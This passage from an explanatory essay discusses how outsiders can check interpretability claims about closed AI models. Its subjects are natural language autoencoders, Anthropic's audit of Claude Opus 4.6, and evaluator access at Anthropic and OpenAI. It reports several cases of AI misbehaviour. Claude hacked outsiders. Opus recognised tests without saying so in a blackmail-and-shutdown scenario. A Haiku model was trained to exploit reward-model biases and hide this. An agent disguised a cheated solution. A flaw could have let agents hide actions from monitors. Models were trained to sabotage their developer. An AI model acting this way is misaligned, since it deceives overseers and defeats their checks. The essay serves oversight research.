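Tests on further models need a clear definition of what counts as the same mechanism. Besides function, position and timing, Trott suggests comparing how components interact with other parts of the model and whether they correspond to similar geometric structures. Attention to the previous token emerged earlier and became stronger in the larger models he studied. This would count as a failure if a researcher had predicted identical timing, but as a success if they had predicted only that the component would exist. Researchers should therefore make the prediction before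 they look at the second model.

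## Checking claims about closed models

Replication on another model helps least when a company makes a claim about the history of its own closed model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. They suspected faulty training data, and found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with an answer in the original language. Llama was not trained on those examples, so no experiment on it can show whether they caused the problem.

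Outsiders often don't know how much open and closed models have in common. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work on readable neurons but regrets that outsiders have "no idea" whether the techniques apply to company models with unpublished architectures. The author still expects at least some of the work to carry over.

### Findings that companies act on

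Anthropic now uses interpretability to audit models before release and to investigate misbehaviour afterwards. Lindsey says in the December 2026 statement on his team's priorities that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Companies can respond by reading their models' activations, which outsiders can't do.

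Lindsey also says that the team has invested heavily in investigating incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the company has a stake in the answer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company, including one about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. The letter attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and Anthropic later retreated from it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

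Findings about closed models also influence research elsewhere. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda began his list of influential case studies with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. His team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that bear directly on safety, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

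### Translating activations into text

One of the tools that Anthropic used to audit Opus 4.6 was a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA turns an activation into a short text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. It consists of two language models:

- The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers give it a fixed prompt and insert the activations for one token, x, at a position where the model would normally receive a word. It then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
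- The reconstructor starts as a copy of the same model's early layers, up to the layer that x came from. It reads the explanation and produces an estimate, x̂.

Training tries to minimise the average error L, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

FVE = 1 − L / V

V is the error from always guessing the average activation. An FVE of 0 therefore means doing no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means no error.

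A verbalizer writes nonsense if it has never seen an activation in place of a word, so the team first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. This training brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that let the reconstructor recover the activation, while training the reconstructor on the same explanations. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

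L does not require an explanation to be true or even readable. The warm-up and an added penalty keep the text readable, but the details are often wrong. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on general themes than on details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They also acknowledge that the summaries introduced "unknown biases". Because Opus 4.5 had to imagine a model's thoughts, the explanations may describe an activation as a thought even when it encodes something simpler, such as the style of a text.

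### How Anthropic tested the explanations

The team compared the explanations with other evidence. In the language-switching case, the NLA's explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue, which led the team to suspect the training data. The faulty examples in that data are good evidence because they existed independently of the NLA, but only Anthropic can look through the data.

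In another case, the team gave Opus a calculator that returned 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The team then traced the circuit and found features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while Opus read the question. Both methods suggest that Opus calculated the answer early, and they are different enough that a shared mistake is unlikely.

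The claim that Opus sometimes recognises a test without saying so is harder to check. In one test, Opus learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Opus declined and never mentioned a test, but an explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe what Opus believed, so the team checked whether the NLA's results changed in the expected direction under three conditions:

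| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests and real use | More than 5% of transcripts flagged in 10 of 16 tests, against 4% of 50 internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Awareness rose or fell as expected in all six tests |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | Awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise |

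In seven of the ten tests above 5%, Opus never mentioned in writing that it might be in a test.

The percentages depend on the grading. The team flagged a transcript if a grading model found signs of awareness in any of 50 explanations. If the grader wrongly flags one explanation in 1,000, it will flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. If it wrongly flags one in 200, it will flag about 22% by mistake. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, but that sample is too small to distinguish between these error rates. Results from the coding sessions suggest that the error rate is low for ordinary work. It could be higher for tests, because the grader has to tell a mention of testing from a description of an exam-like question.

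The comparisons could also be explained by Opus recognising the style of a benchmark without drawing any conclusion about its own situation. A realistic rewrite removes both the style and the reason for suspicion, so measured awareness would fall in either case. The team claims only that its measure rises and falls with the model's belief, and warns against reading 20% as a 20% chance that Opus thinks it is in a test. The important question for safety is whether this recognition changes what Opus does, which an evaluator with access could test by suppressing the recognition and counting how often Opus misbehaves.

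Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models (which score answers during training) and to hide this. An AI agent with an NLA could find the root cause of this behavior without searching the training data, but agents with SAEs and no NLA did not reliably find it.

This success depended on the layer. The output of an NLA just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but the output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. The team had chosen the earlier layer because previous research had located a relevant feature there, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't have that information. In the evaluations of NLAs during training, the NLA for Opus 4.6 was also two-thirds of the way through the model. The right depth may be different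 in Opus, but an evaluator should try more than one depth before concluding that a model has no hidden goal.

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic published training code and finished NLAs for open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a version that people can try online. A comment in the Hacker News discussion *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The paper also includes the main prompts, a rule for scaling activations and the relative depth of the layers. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. A well-funded outside group could therefore repeat it.

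Publishing either part of an NLA for Claude would reveal much of the model, which Anthropic keeps closed for safety and competitive reasons. Unlike an SAE, which is a separate network, an NLA's verbalizer is a retrained copy of the whole model, and its reconstructor contains the model's early layers. Even with both parts, outsiders would need Claude's activations to check a finding about Claude.

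Llama 3.3 70B is a good model for an outside test of the method because it has an NLA and a public version with a hidden goal, built after Anthropic's auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs seem to work across fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. An outside team could therefore check whether the existing NLA exposes the goal, and train a new one if it doesn't.

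Outsiders can sometimes check the behaviour that a company set out to explain, but even this can fail. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a rule rewarding even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and steered Opus with the difference, Opus gave more odd numbers. The paper notes that the experiment is sensitive to sampling settings and so "appears non-replicable on the public API", the service through which customers send prompts to Claude. Without this note, an outsider who got odd numbers would have good reason to doubt the result.

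### Reviewing the company's documents

The easiest form of outside review is to read what the company wrote. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which includes a section of about a page called "Exploratory interpretability investigations". METR found the report's evidence generally clear but thought further analysis would have improved it in places. In this kind of review, METR criticises the evidence the developer presents but does not build an independent case.

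METR can also ask questions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a section of another Anthropic report, lists the material METR had: five passages hidden from the public, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material can reveal a missing comparison or an overconfident conclusion, but someone has to run the NLA again to find out whether the same explanations would appear on new transcripts.

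An outside report can also repeat a company's finding without checking it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary, one of the METR report's examples comes from an Anthropic system card. An AI agent had widened a confidence interval to make a cheated solution look plausible, and Anthropic's interpretability work found active features for "strategic manipulation". If the summary is accurate, the company's evidence influences outside assessments, but METR's use of the example doesn't show that METR examined the features itself.

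### Access without publishing the weights

Outsiders can check claims about a closed model in at least four ways that go beyond reading documents but still keep the weights private. The entries on what each method can verify and what it can expose are partly inferences from the terms that companies have agreed to so far.

| Form of access | What it can verify | What it exposes | Use for interpretability |
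|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Whether a result repeats, and what the company left out | Internal documents, code and possibly architecture | OpenAI has engaged Goodfire to analyse model internals |
| Supervised research access | The result of an agreed experiment | What the project requires | A 2026 pilot at OpenAI examined monitoring software instead |
| Remote tools | Whether a finding holds for prompts the outsider chooses | Outputs, and perhaps traces of training data | Neuronpedia offers this for open models |
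| A second internal team | Coding errors and weak interpretations | Nothing outside the company | Anthropic has used separate teams on models with planted goals |

#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

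METR's arrangement is more independent. On 15 October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. The article also says that Anthropic plans three levels of access, and that evaluators at the lowest level need permission to publish.

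These terms would allow a serious check of the evaluation-awareness claim if the six can run the interpretability tools. They could choose new transcripts, write their own grading rule and repeat the analysis at several layers. Training a second NLA for Opus would better test whether the explanations depend on one training run, but it would cost far more, and the six have many other risks to assess.

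OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. This is the most direct use of outside interpretability experts in any of the agreements, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Another group should check any finding about an OpenAI model that comes from Goodfire's tools.

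Apollo Research, an evaluator of AI deception, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess claims including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers might therefore learn that Apollo accepts an interpretability result but not see the examples that persuaded it.

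Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. METR's first project covers one large training run, and Transluce, the fourth organisation, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat.

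#### Supervised research access

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could inspect internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

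The visit shows that a small outside team can find mistakes in a few weeks. The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

To check an interpretability claim, the visitors could bring a written plan that names the prompts, the layers and the result that would count against the claim. Company staff could run the experiment while the visitors watched. To keep the model's size secret, both sides could agree in advance to publish success rates and relative layer depths but no raw activations. They should also agree to publish the outcome even if the finding fails, or the public will see only confirmations.

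#### Remote tools

An outsider could also send an experiment to the company and receive only the result. NLAs make this easier because researchers can steer a model by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the scaled difference between the two to Opus's activations while it was writing a couplet. With enough steering, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house", though the method succeeded only about half the time.

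An outsider using a remote version of this tool would submit the edited explanation and get back a set of couplets, without seeing an activation or learning the model's width. The tool should also run random edits of the same strength, so the outsider can tell whether the meaning of the edit mattered.

Explanations could still reveal some of the training data. In the hidden-goal test, Anthropic had trained Haiku on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. Explanations sometimes mentioned the study, although the NLA's own training data didn't include those documents. A company would probably want to filter the explanations, and would have to tell users when it did. Users would also have to trust that the tool ran on the stated model. They could compare its ordinary answers with those of the public service, but the even-number experiment shows that the two can differ for reasons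 other than deception.

#### A second internal team

A second team inside the company can check a finding without exposing anything to outsiders. The team can use the original model, data and code, which makes an internal check the only realistic option for some incidents. But both teams have the same employer, and the second may share the first team's assumptions.

Anthropic already does some internal review. METR says in its review of an earlier sabotage report that it received a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team (METR, 2025). Sharing such critiques lets an outside reviewer see which objections the company raised itself and whether it answered them.

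An internal check is more demanding when one team plants problems for another to find, because everyone can then see when the second team is wrong. "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes a January 2026 test of whether the company's auditing methods could catch models trained to sabotage it overtly. The test was limited to overt sabotage, and a covert saboteur would be harder to catch. To test an interpretability tool in the same way, one team could train several models, give only some of them a hidden goal, and ask another team to identify those models with the tool. The normal models would show how often the tool raises a false alarm, and the company could publish that rate without revealing anything about the models it sells.
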